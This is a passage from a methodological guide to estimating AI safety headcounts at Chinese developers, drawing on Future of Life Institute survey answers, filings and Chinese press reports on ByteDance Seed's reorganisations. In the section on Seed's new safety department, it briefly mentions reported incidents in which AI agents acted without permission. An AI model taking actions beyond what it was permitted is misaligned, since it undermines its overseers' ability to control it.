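# Estimating how many people Chinese AI developers employ on safety

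## What counts as a safety employee at a Chinese AI developer

An AI developer's safety headcount is the number of people it employs on safety at a given date, under a stated definition of safety work. Among the people hired to keep large AI models from causing harm, some study whether future systems might deceive their makers, some train today's chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and others review content or keep intruders out of the servers. Chinese developers rarely publish how many such people they have, so outsiders estimate the number from company statements, press reports, job advertisements and the names on research papers. Their estimates depend heavily on which of these jobs they count as safety work.

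The number of safety employees matters because outsiders have few other measures of effort, and because it already affects how they judge companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has an expert panel grade AI developers twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers slightly raised the marks of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for having dedicated safety teams, although neither company had published a safety framework and Alibaba Cloud had not disclosed the size of its team.

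There are no official statistics on safety staff at Chinese AI developers. China's nearest counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and it mainly took part in international discussions and did not supervise developers. The closest thing to a regular count is a voluntary survey by the Future of Life Institute. Five of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The index did not include ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax. American companies also withheld numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams in the survey but did not give their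 size, while the Chinese developer Z.ai put its team at "10+".

### Six developers, two kinds of company

Four of the developers are stand-alone companies that began as startups. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, became widely known for its R1 reasoning model. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it, and MiniMax makes language models and video generators.

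The other two are units inside large groups. The Qwen team builds the language models of the same name at Alibaba Cloud, whose parent also owns one of China's largest online retailers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, founded Seed in 2023 to build its models. China has other AI developers besides these six. *Red Lines* (2026), an American national-security assessment, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models, which anyone can download.

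A startup's safety staff are all on one payroll, but Qwen and Seed can also draw on security engineers, lawyers and reviewers employed by their parent companies. An estimate for "Alibaba" may therefore be many times larger than one for "Qwen" even if both are correct.

### Narrow, middle and broad counts

Three definitions cover most of what people mean by safety staff, each containing the one before.

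The narrow count covers staff whose main job is research on forward-looking risks. Their topics are misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), interpretability, oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The middle count adds staff who make current models safer through safety training, evaluations, jailbreak prevention, and classifiers that detect harmful requests or answers. The broad count adds staff who work on content moderation, regulatory compliance, cybersecurity and safety policy.

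In its survey, the Future of Life Institute makes a similar distinction between the first two. It asks companies to separate "immediate product safety", such as jailbreak prevention, from "forward-looking/fundamental research", such as mechanistic interpretability.

Five sample jobs show how the definitions work. The last column lists Chinese words that a reader might expect in the job title or advertisement.

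| Job | Main duty | Included in | Likely Chinese terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | Works out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does | Narrow, middle, broad | 可解释性 (interpretability), 对齐 (alignment) |
| Jailbreak-defence engineer | Stops prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training | Middle, broad | 大模型安全 (large-model safety), 越狱 (jailbreak) |
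| Content reviewer | Checks what users and models produce against content rules | Broad | 内容安全 (content safety), 审核 (review) |
| Network security engineer | Protects servers, data and model files from intruders | Broad | 网络安全 (cybersecurity) |
| Algorithm-filing officer | Prepares the documents and tests that the regulator requires | Broad | 备案 (filing), 合规 (compliance) |

The last of these jobs exists because of Chinese regulation. Developers must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they can legally launch it, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains. The accompanying standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. Developers need staff to write the questions, run them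 and keep the records. Chinese regulators call this safety work, and a fair count of safety staff in the Chinese sense would include it, but it has little to do with whether a model might escape human control.

People who write the test questions are harder to classify than people who file the forms, because the middle count includes evaluations. A workable rule is to put the job in the middle count if the results go back to the people training the model, who then change it, and to treat it as compliance if the results go only into the filing. Network security stays in the broad count, even though keeping thieves away from a powerful model may prevent more harm than many research projects do. The reason is that the same engineers usually protect the payroll system as well, and an outsider cannot separate the two.

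Duties are also a better guide than titles. ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst* job belongs in the middle count because its duties include designing safety evaluations and analysing the results to guide changes to the model. The advertisement accepts degrees in journalism, law or international relations, which on their own might suggest a content reviewer.

The choice of definition can affect the count more than anything else. For example, a developer might employ 5 interpretability researchers, 15 jailbreak-defence engineers, 60 content reviewers, 15 network security engineers and 5 filing officers. Its narrow count would be 5, its middle count 20 and its broad count 100, so two analysts with perfect information about the company could publish figures that differ by a factor of 20.

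For ByteDance, the broad count needs a further limit. People who review short videos on TikTok are content moderators too, and including them would produce a very large number that has almost nothing to do with AI models. It makes sense to count only staff whose work concerns the models or the products built on them, and to state this limit alongside the estimate.

### The double meaning of 安全

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (anquan), for both "safety" and "security", so the name of a company's 安全 team doesn't show on its own whether the team studies deceptive models or maintains the firewall.

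Translators have handled this in different ways. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, keeps both senses with a slash, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" for a text that soon turns to Asimov's laws of robotics and public worry about the ethics of AI, which most English-speaking researchers would call safety. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle. The English version of a pledge on 人工智能安全 that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 translates the phrase as "AI safety and security", as China Media Project noted.

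An English headline about a new Chinese "safety" unit should therefore be checked against the unit's duties. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a top-level department, at the same level as Seed, whose work covers finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. Most of that is data work. Counting the whole department as safety staff because of its name would inflate any of the three counts.

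Longer Chinese terms narrow the meaning, though each has a catch:

- 对齐 (duiqi) means alignment, and points to the narrow or middle count. The Chinese government think tank CAICT lists 价值对齐失效, "value alignment lapses", as a risk in its own right. But model trainers also use 对齐 for the ordinary work of getting a chatbot to follow instructions, so an engineer with the word in the job title may do no safety work at all.
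- 内容安全 (neirong anquan) means content safety, and usually points to moderation and the broad count. The boundary has started to blur with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. CAICT and the financial-technology company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched sensitive categories, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes their name for it, a "new type of content security risk". An engineer who retrains a model to fix that belongs in the middle count.
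- 网络安全 (wangluo anquan) means cybersecurity, and belongs in the broad count. An engineer who tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is an exception, since that is research on a dangerous capability.
- 风控 (fengkong), short for risk control, generally refers to fraud, spam and abuse of accounts. It enters the broad count where the risk comes from a model or its users. Staff who block stolen credit cards fall outside all three counts.

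Employers mix these fields when they hire. One job advertisement for Seed lists experience in any of AI safety, trust and safety, risk consulting or risk management as a preferred qualification. A former fraud analyst may therefore hold an AI safety job, and a search of employees' past titles would misclassify that person.

### Where safety staff sit

Safety employees are easiest to find on a named safety team. ByteDance Seed's *Responsible AI* page listed such a team alongside those for vision, speech and robotics, with an opening for a research scientist in San Jose, California. A count that covers only staff in China would miss that post. Named teams usually include people from both the narrow and middle counts, and an outsider who knows only the team's size cannot separate them.

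Other safety staff work inside the team that does post-training, the stage at which developers teach a finished language model to follow instructions and refuse some of them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents classifiers that judge whether a model's outputs are safe, and it lists the Qwen Team itself as the author. The people who built these classifiers belong in the middle count, but their team's name doesn't show that they work on safety. Outsiders probably miss this group more often than any other, because its members may work on safety one month and coding ability the next.

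Safety staff at Chinese AI developers have traditionally worked in the parent group's security and compliance units. Before ByteDance's Seed set up its own safety and alignment department in October 2026, most Chinese model teams had left safety and alignment to the company-wide compliance system, according to *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026), a DoNews report that relayed the Shanghai outlet The Paper. In a startup, the company's own legal and security staff do this work.

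Alibaba does safety work at both levels, which the Future of Life Institute describes as one layer in the Qwen team and another in Alibaba's security team. According to its *Model Governance* page, Alibaba enforces the rules for Qwen through automated checks, human review and user reports. The page gives no figure for the reviewers, who would belong in the broad count. Alibaba also has safety researchers at the group level, alongside reviewers and lawyers. *Oyster-I* (2025), a paper on training models to answer risky requests constructively instead of simply refusing, is credited to Alibaba AAIG, not the Qwen Team. The Oyster-I researchers therefore belong in a middle count for Alibaba but not in one for Qwen alone.

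### People, working time and shares

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their time on safety make one FTE. The difference between FTEs and headcount matters most for post-training teams. If 20 post-training engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they amount to 2 FTEs. An analyst who counts everyone with any safety duties would get 20, and one who counts only people whose main job is safety would get zero. The Future of Life Institute asks companies for technical FTEs but tells them to count each person once, by primary team. Under that instruction, the 20 engineers would not be counted, while a safety team member who spends half the week on other work would count in full.

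It is also easy to confuse stock, the number of staff in post on a given date, with flow, the hiring and departures over a period. A team that starts the year with 20 people, hires 8 and loses 5 ends it with 23. Someone who saw only the eight job advertisements might report growth of 40%, when the team grew by 15%. Transfers can also be mistaken for growth. ByteDance staffed Seed's new department with the old Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team, but people who move between units don't increase the company's safety headcount if they were already doing safety work.

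An analyst can express a safety headcount as a share of total staff or of total technical staff, but both numbers have to cover the same organisation. In a hypothetical model lab of 400 people, twenty safety staff make up 5%. If the lab's parent group has 100,000 employees, the same twenty make up 0.02% of the group, a figure that mostly reflects the size of the group's other businesses. A broad count that includes the parent's reviewers and security engineers should be divided by the parent's total staff, or at least by its staff who work on AI.

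An estimate that others can check has to state the company unit, the date, the definition, the method and the range. For an imaginary developer, it might read: "On 1 December 2026, the model lab had 15 to 40 safety employees across all countries, most likely about 25. This is the middle count, with people counted by main duty, and it is based on job advertisements and paper authors." A disclosed figure of "10+" gives only a floor, or minimum, so the upper end of the range has to come from other evidence.

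## What the companies disclose

A developer's own statement is the most direct evidence of its safety headcount. For Chinese developers, the best source of such statements is the company survey used for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which includes a question about staffing. Stock-exchange filings give total staff, which an analyst needs to calculate the share working on safety, but they don't give the safety headcount itself.

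### The staffing question

The Future of Life Institute asks companies with one or more teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research" for each team's name, its mission (product safety or forward-looking research) and its approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff (researchers and research engineers). Its examples of such research include scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors), AI control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model), dangerous-capability evaluations and mechanistic interpretability.

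A full answer would give a good narrow count. Its middle count would be slightly low, because it may leave out engineers who work on refusals inside a general post-training team. It would be of little use for the broad count, which includes lawyers, policy staff and content reviewers, who are not technical staff.

The institute emailed the latest survey on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the answers in the July index describe the companies as of that spring. Companies could skip any question. The institute asked them not to share confidential information and told them that it planned to publish every response in full. A company could therefore easily avoid disclosing the size of its safety team, whether because the team was embarrassingly small or because it was large and the company didn't want to describe it to competitors.

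These are the Chinese developers' answers in the last three editions:

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Declined to answer | "20~30" across three teams | "10+" in one team |
| DeepSeek | No survey response | No survey response | No survey response |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | No survey response | No survey response |
| ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not in the index | Not in the index | Not in the index |

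### Z.ai's Safety Center

In 2026 Z.ai named one team, the "Safety Center", with "10+" technical FTEs. It described the team's mission as immediate product safety and listed jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an "online safety controller", presumably software that checks requests and answers while people use the model.

This means Z.ai's middle count was at least 10 in spring 2026, and therefore its broad count was too. The narrow count could still be zero, because everyone in the Safety Center may work on current products.

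The natural guess is that Z.ai's Safety Center has between 10 and 20 safety engineers, because a company with 60 would probably have written "50+" or "60". This guess depends on an assumption about how companies round, and it doesn't count any safety specialists on Z.ai's other teams.

Some of Z.ai's other answers suggest that it also does forward-looking work. It told the Future of Life Institute that its risk rules for internal use of its models cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and that it analyses internal interactions with its models for abnormal activity. In the institute's Summer 2025 survey, it also reported a test in which developers deliberately train a model to excel at dangerous tasks in domains including biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

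However, the 2026 index found no details of biological or chemical risk evaluations for GLM-5, the Z.ai model it assessed, and no Z.ai papers in its collection of technical research relevant to extreme risks. Z.ai may have a few specialists whom it didn't list, or its product-safety engineers may do this work on the side. In the second case, the narrow count would be zero even though the work exists, because it includes people only by their main job.

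### Why "20~30" and "10+" do not show a cut

Z.ai's earlier answers make the 2026 figure harder to interpret. In the Summer 2025 edition, it called the matter "company confidential". In the Winter 2025 edition, for which the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 8 November 2025, it named evaluation, safety and post-training teams and gave "20~30" as the number of technical FTEs. It preferred not to describe the teams' mission.

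Someone who put the two numbers side by side might report that Z.ai halved its safety staff in about six months. The answers don't support this, because they cover different units. At least three histories fit them equally well:

- **No change.** In November the evaluation team had 7 people, the safety team 12 and the post-training team 6, which makes 25. The safety team then became the Safety Center, still with 12 people. Z.ai could truthfully answer "20~30" and later "10+" although nobody had left.
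- **Growth.** The safety team had 5 of the 25 people in November. It hired 7 more, became the Safety Center and again had 12.
- **A cut.** All 25 people worked mainly on safety in November. Thirteen of them left or moved to other work, and the remaining 12 formed the Safety Center.

Z.ai didn't explain whether its Winter 2025 figure, "20~30", covered everyone in post-training, which involves much more than safety. If the figure included the whole team, some of those people were mainly improving the model's coding or conversation and don't belong in the middle count. The number of safety staff could therefore be below 20.

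From these disclosures alone, a range of 10 to 30 seems reasonable for Z.ai's middle count in spring 2026. The lower end is the minimum Z.ai itself gave. The upper end has much weaker support because it comes from the older answer. It assumes that Z.ai didn't hire heavily between that answer and spring 2026, and that its list of teams didn't leave out many safety specialists.

### How far to trust a company's own figure

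All of this relies on Z.ai's own account. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies also have a reason to present themselves well, since the expert panel sees their answers before grading the companies.

Another of Z.ai's answers gives some reason for caution. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 survey, the company described its safety framework as published, with implementation in progress. In the same edition, the institute urged Z.ai to publish the framework it had promised at the Seoul AI summit. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai answered that it had not published an official framework. Whoever filled in the earlier form may have misread the options, but companies' answers to this survey can be wrong, including the numbers they enter.

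The "10+" is still plausible. Ten engineers is a modest claim for a company that runs a public chatbot and has to meet Chinese content rules, and one trying to impress the panel could have chosen a bigger number. It is sensible to use the figure, attribute it to Z.ai and look for independent signs of the team, such as job advertisements that name it.

### American companies: team names but few numbers

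In their answers, the American companies gave more detail about the kind of safety work they do than about how many people do it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Johannes Heidecke leads Safety Systems and Mia Glaese leads Alignment. It also listed eight "subteams and projects", including mechanistic interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and work against scheming. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team (which looks for dangerous capabilities), safeguards "and more". Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security.

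A headcount calculated by multiplying the number of teams by a typical team size depends almost entirely on the size chosen. OpenAI's eight entries would give a total of 40 with 5 people in each, and 120 with 15. Since OpenAI mixed subteams with projects, the same person could also appear under several entries. Usable numbers for these companies come from outside estimates.

Google DeepMind returned the survey, but its cell for the staffing question is blank. The index's grading sheet for the panel also has no entry for Google DeepMind's safety team, although it repeats the other four respondents' descriptions of theirs. But the published table contains at least one apparent copying error. In the row just above the staffing question, OpenAI's column holds an answer about 3.1 Pro, a Google model. Readers can check the blank against Google DeepMind's individual response, which the index links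 to separately.

Even if the blank is accurate, it does not mean that Google DeepMind has no safety researchers. The index counts 40 Google DeepMind papers in the collection on extreme risks, compared with 46 for Anthropic and 28 for OpenAI.

Elon Musk's xAI was the only company besides Z.ai to give a number in these three editions. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 survey, it reported three FTEs who combined forward-looking research with work such as jailbreak prevention, and one more in product safety. Its middle count is therefore four, and its narrow count is between zero and three, depending on how the first three people divided their time. In 2026 xAI didn't return the survey, and the index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. The four people may have left, or the company may just have stopped answering.

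The two companies that gave numbers reported small safety teams, and neither has a paper in the index's collection. The three companies with the most papers gave no numbers. This is weak evidence, given so few companies, that a company that doesn't disclose the size of its safety team doesn't necessarily have a small one.

### Alibaba, DeepSeek and the companies outside the index

Alibaba's most useful disclosure is still that it has one safety layer in the Qwen team and another in the group's security team. The Future of Life Institute does not give the size of either.

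An estimate for Alibaba should keep the two layers apart. People in the Qwen layer probably belong in the middle count, as they work on the model's own behaviour. The security team is likely to be a mixture. Some of its members may test or filter Qwen models, which would put them in the middle count for Alibaba, while others protect servers or shopping accounts. If the Qwen layer had 15 people and the security team had 200, of whom 30 worked on AI models, Alibaba's middle count could be as high as 45. An analyst who saw only the Qwen layer would report 15, and one who counted the whole security team would report 215. (These numbers are invented, and only the two-layer structure comes from the index.)

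DeepSeek has disclosed even less, but there are signs that someone there works on safety in the broad sense. The index lists DeepSeek among the drafters of a Chinese national standard on security requirements for generative AI services. The standard covers training data, model safety and safety assessment. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have also signed an industry pledge that asks companies to appoint a leader for AI security and safety and to "establish specialized teams" for risk assessment. Their signatures don't show whether these teams exist or how many people are in them.

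In a spreadsheet, the cells for DeepSeek and Alibaba should therefore stay empty. Entering zeros alongside Z.ai's 10 would give the three Chinese companies in the index an average of 3.3 safety staff, a number that mostly reflects who answered the survey. The data support only the claim that the three together had at least 10, counting Z.ai's staff alone.

The institute never asked ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax, so their absence from the index is not evidence about their openness or their safety staff. It chose companies by their models' position on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026, their continued investment in frontier models, and their region. Recording the reason for every gap ("not asked", "no response", "declined" or "question left blank") is useful because a company that declines one year may answer the next, as Z.ai did.

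### Finding the total number of staff

The survey has no question about total staff, so the denominator has to come from another document. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses and later reports are on the stock exchange's website. Z.ai files under its registered English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. A Hong Kong prospectus normally breaks down employees by function, and the research and development figure is the appropriate denominator for technical safety staff. Annual reports update the total. Alibaba's annual report gives the number of employees for the whole group, so it suits only a group-wide estimate.

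Neither Hong Kong's listing rules nor the American rules for Alibaba's annual report require a count of AI safety staff. Hong Kong's sustainability reporting code calls for a breakdown of the workforce by gender, age group, type of employment and region. A company can meet these requirements without disclosing whether it has a safety team.

A keyword search of these reports can mislead. The Hong Kong code has a section on health and safety at work, where companies report deaths and working days lost to injury. In the Chinese versions, 安全 can refer to workplace safety, data security or product safety. A sentence about "safety personnel" may therefore refer to workplace safety inspectors.

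Privately held developers don't have to publish reports of this kind. Press reports may give their total headcount, but often omit the date and whether the number includes interns or contractors. Contractors matter most for the broad count, because companies often outsource content review. If the safety headcount includes outsourced reviewers and the total covers only employees, the share will be too high.

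### Matching the dates

Safety headcounts and staff totals rarely refer to the same day. For a growing company, the simplest remedy is to interpolate between two reported totals. Suppose a developer had 600 research and development staff on 31 December and 720 on 30 June, and reported "10+" safety staff in a mid-May survey. About four and a half of the six months had passed by then, so the estimated total is 600 + 120 × 4.5/6 = 690, and the safety share is at least 10/690, or about 1.4%. Using the December total would raise that minimum to about 1.7%, because it leaves out everyone hired since.

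Because the headcount is a minimum, the share is too. If "10+" meant 18 people, the share would be 2.6%, so a table that printed 1.4% without "at least" would understate it by almost half.

A reported minimum can also go out of date. Z.ai's "10+" was a minimum for spring 2026, and some of those people could have left by December. If staff left at a rate of 20% a year and the company replaced none of them, a team of 10 would shrink to about 9 in seven months. Replacement hiring makes that unlikely, and Z.ai may well have more safety staff now than it did then. But an estimate for December should either date the figure to spring or lower the minimum slightly.

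## Organizational announcements and Chinese-language reporting

The Future of Life Institute's survey gives a staffing figure for only one of the six developers, Z.ai. For the others, the best evidence of a safety team is often a reorganisation, in which the company creates a unit, names its head and moves people into it. The Chinese press reports the change within hours. These reports usually establish that a team exists, who runs it and what it is for, but seldom give its size.

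The analyst searches in Chinese, traces repeated stories to their first source, and for every unit records the date, the reporting line, the remit and where its staff came from. The analyst then separates new posts from transfers. Two ByteDance reorganisations in 2026 show how much can go wrong at each step.

### Searching in Chinese

English-language reports tend to come later than Chinese ones and leave out details. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) appeared two days after the first Chinese articles on Seed's new department. It covered the 10 open positions but not the existing staff who were moving to the department, so someone who read only English could have assumed that the whole team would be new hires.

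These names are a starting point for searches. Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models, is included because it is a large developer outside the six.

| Developer | Company name in Chinese | Models, products or units |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 智谱 | GLM |
| DeepSeek | 深度求索 | DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | 阿里巴巴, 阿里云 | 千问, 通义 (both used for Qwen) |
| ByteDance | 字节跳动, 字节 | Seed, 豆包 (Doubao) |
| Moonshot | 月之暗面 | Kimi |
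| MiniMax | 稀宇科技 | 海螺 (Hailuo) |
| Tencent | 腾讯 | 混元 (Hunyuan) |

A query should combine a company or unit name with 安全 (safety or security) or 对齐 (alignment), and with a word for the change itself, such as 成立 (establish), 部门 (department) or 组织调整 (reorganisation). Once a report names the head of a unit, searching for that person can also help, since later articles may mention the person but not the unit. Searching for a name works much better in Chinese characters than in the Latin spelling, because 严林 is far more specific than "Yan Lin". Executives may also use an English name. For example, the head of ByteDance's August data unit appears as Wang Yinglei in TechNode's report and as Adam Wang in the English version of a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr.

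### One email, many articles

On 13 October 2026, Chinese outlets reported that an internal email at Seed had announced a department called "Seed Model-Alignment&Preparedness". Yan Lin (严林) would lead it and report to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The old Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team would join the department.

Caijing, IT Home, Yicai and Beijing Business Today all carried the news that day. The technology site DoNews carried it twice, in 杨's article and in a machine-written brief, DoNews' *字节跳动Seed成立国内首个AI安全与对齐部门* (2026). A search therefore returns at least six articles, but their sourcing makes them weaker confirmation than that number suggests.

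| Article | Time on 13 October | Source it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Caijing | 11:35 | None |
| IT Home | 11:56 | Sina Tech |
| DoNews (machine-written) | 12:01 | None |
| Yicai | 12:47 | None, but names its reporter |
| Beijing Business Today | 14:15 | Its own reporter |
| 杨 | 14:53 | The Paper |

Apart from the machine-written brief, the articles share whole sentences almost word for word, including the one about the transfers, so they should count as one source regardless of their bylines. The most likely explanation is that ByteDance, or someone there, gave several newsrooms the same text. The earliest timestamp doesn't establish where the story began, because Caijing credited nobody and the original Sina Tech or The Paper articles may have come out before 11:35.

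A few stock phrases in Chinese news help with this kind of tracing:

- 获悉 ("has learned") means that the outlet claims to have the information itself. Beijing Business Today used it for a text that other outlets had already published, so the claim needs checking.
- 据…报道 ("according to a report by …") means that the outlet is passing on someone else's story, and names the next place to look.
- 据悉 and 据了解 ("it is understood") introduce information without a source. In company news, the source is often the company.
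- 据公司方面介绍 ("according to the company") attributes the statement openly, which makes it more useful than the vaguer phrases.

Outlets also change the story when they copy it. IT Home reported the news, then gave background on recent incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted without permission. The machine-written DoNews brief, published five minutes later, presented those incidents as the reason for the new department. Caijing, Yicai and 杨 gave the reason as stronger investment in safety and alignment, and did not link the decision to any incident abroad.

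On 14 October, Seed published a recruitment post for the department on its official WeChat account, confirming that the department existed. The evidence for Yan Lin's appointment and the transfers still comes from press reports of the email, though ByteDance would have had little reason to let a false version circulate for long.

### What the new department adds to the count

The department's responsibilities put its staff in at least the middle count. 杨 listed these as rules for model behaviour, safety evaluation, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring. The department is also meant to make agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) safer and to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The list does not include content moderation, legal compliance or office cybersecurity, so ByteDance's broad count would have to include people elsewhere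 in the company.

The recruitment post divides the work into three areas, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026). The first, basic safety work, covers behavioural rules, evaluations and the model's ability to recognise and resist risks. The second is better safety training at every stage of building a model, including automated contests in which models attack and defend against each other. The third is preparation for unknown risks, with systems to monitor them, block them and trace their causes. AsiaOne also mentioned tools to explain model behaviour, which suggests interpretability research. Some of the department's staff therefore probably belong in the narrow count, but ByteDance has not said how it divides staff between these areas.

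It has not said how many people transferred either. 郑嘉意 of Wallstreetcn, one of the few reporters to add to the shared text, noted that the proportions and roles of the two transferred groups were not public.

The only number ByteDance gave is for recruitment. Seed invited applications for 10 researchers, to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California, and promised them computing power and resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. These 10 posts are planned additions to a team of unknown size, but they could easily be misrecorded as the team's total headcount.

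An example with invented numbers shows how much estimates of the increase in safety staff can differ. Suppose the Responsible AI team had 15 people, all working on safety, and 10 more came from Chat, 4 of whom already worked mainly on safety. The new department would start with 25 people, but if ByteDance had no other safety staff, its middle count would rise only from 19 to 25, because six people had changed to safety work. If Seed then filled all 10 vacancies and nobody left, the count would reach 35, a total increase of 16. An analyst who treated the whole department as new would report an increase of 35, and one who looked only at the recruitment post would report 10.

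The growth rate is just as uncertain. Ten hires would double a department of 10 but enlarge one of 100 by only a tenth.

For an estimate dated December 2026, it is safer not to add all 10 of the researchers ByteDance Seed is recruiting through its careers page, because some of the posts may still be open. Seed began looking only about seven weeks before early December, and employees in China normally have to give 30 days' notice before leaving a job. Some of the new researchers may have started by then, but probably not all of them. A reasonable range is 0 to 10, with the lower half more likely.

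Ten is also a small part of Seed's recruitment. In April 2026 Seed planned to hire about 100 graduates and interns, according to *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (心月, 2026). *字节凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026) counted 257 AI-related openings at Seed on ByteDance's recruitment site on 5 October, nine days before the safety posts opened. These comparisons are only a guide to scale, because one opening can lead to several hires and Seed was looking for senior researchers for the safety posts, not new graduates.

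### Was it the first in China?

Several outlets repeated the claim that Seed was the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. IT Home and the machine-written brief presented this as fact, while 杨 prefaced it with "it is understood". A day later, 证券时报网's *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险* attributed it to ByteDance. Caijing and Yicai left it out. The claim therefore seems to come from ByteDance, which had an obvious interest in making it.

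If "first" means the first Chinese developer with a dedicated safety team, the claim is wrong. Z.ai had reported its Safety Center to the Future of Life Institute by early June, at least four months before the email at Seed. Seed's own Responsible AI team would also contradict the claim.

ByteDance's exact wording is harder to refute because it referred to a separate *department* for safety *and alignment*. Z.ai described the Safety Center's mission as product safety and did not say whether the centre is a separate department or part of a larger one. Seed may well be the first to combine current safety work, alignment research and preparation for future dangers in one unit under the head of its lab. The claim is best attributed to ByteDance and is true at most in this limited sense.

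Entering zero for every other Chinese developer would be a mistake, because safety staff can work in post-training or compliance teams instead of a separate safety department.

### The August "safety" department

ByteDance's other reorganisation created a unit for AI data and 安全, which the press reported in August 2026. The unit does mostly data work. TechNode translated 安全 as "safety", while *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, the English version of Cheng's report for 36Kr, uses "security".

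36Kr, citing several unnamed sources, gives an unusually detailed account of the unit. It grew partly out of a data team founded in 2023, which at first had around 100 employees, including product managers, data engineers, buyers, quality controllers, and security and compliance staff. In early June, ByteDance began merging in other data teams from around the company. The combined organisation has around 1,000 people and provides training data for all of ByteDance's foundation models.

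If the October department had 35 people, as in the invented example, an analyst who also counted them as safety staff would multiply the middle count by almost 30.

Even so, zero may be slightly too low. ByteDance's advertised *Model Safety Analyst* job was in its "LLM Global Data Team". If that team is now part of the August unit, a few of its people belong in the middle count. Some of the security and compliance staff may belong in the broad count if they work on models or AI products. Without figures for either group, it is sensible to exclude the unit and note that it may contain some safety evaluators.

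The same 36Kr article says that more than 1,000 people at ByteDance evaluated data for the video model Seedance. That figure includes everyone involved in evaluating one product and is not the size of the new unit. "Evaluation" here mostly means judging the quality of videos, so someone searching for evaluators by keyword could mistake these people for staff who test models for dangerous behaviour.

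### When insiders and the company disagree

A dispute in September shows how to weigh anonymous sources against official ones. The business outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance was shrinking its Session team, which works on users' conversations with its chatbot Doubao. The team had about 50 people. Relaying the LatePost report, *消息称豆包开始收缩对话团队* (杨, 2026) put the expected cut at about half, while *豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (字母榜, 2026) put it at a third. LatePost may have revised its article between the two, or one of them may have copied the figure wrongly.

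Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, then replied on the social network Weibo that the team had fewer than 50 people, that the changes affected 11 of them, and that three of those had left the company, according to 澎湃新闻's *豆包对话团队砍掉一半？豆包回应* (2026). The reported reduction is therefore about 25, about 17, 11 or 3, depending on the article and on whether one counts departures from the team or from ByteDance.

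Liu is a named source with access to the staff list, and gave exact numbers that colleagues could have contradicted. But it was also Liu's job to defend the company, and 字母榜 noted that the reply did not directly address the other changes LatePost had described, including cuts to a post-training team at Seed. LatePost's anonymous insiders had no public reputation at stake, but they revealed news that ByteDance had not announced. The most reliable figure is the team's size of just under 50, since both sides agree on it. A reasonable range for the size of the cut is 11 to 25.

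None of this gives the size of the "Chat team" in the October email. The figure of "about 50" is for the Session team, which belongs to the Doubao product group. The October transfers more likely came from Product Posttrain-Chat, a separate department that was already part of Seed, though no outlet has confirmed this. TechNode listed it among four departments that Seed had created in an earlier reorganisation. LatePost had also reported that some of its staff were moving to other departments because there was less work for them. If the safety department took in more of them in October, part of its growth came from a declining chat business. That would still count as growth in safety staff if their main work changed.

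Favourable articles are still useful for facts that the company supplied. 心月's report on graduate recruitment, for instance, praises Seed's pay and employee share scheme, but there is no particular reason to doubt its figure of about 100 planned hires. Praise from outside experts is less useful. 证券时报网 quoted Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who called ByteDance's change a key step in putting AI governance into practice. Wang is a named source but gave no information about the staff involved.

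### Leads on the other developers

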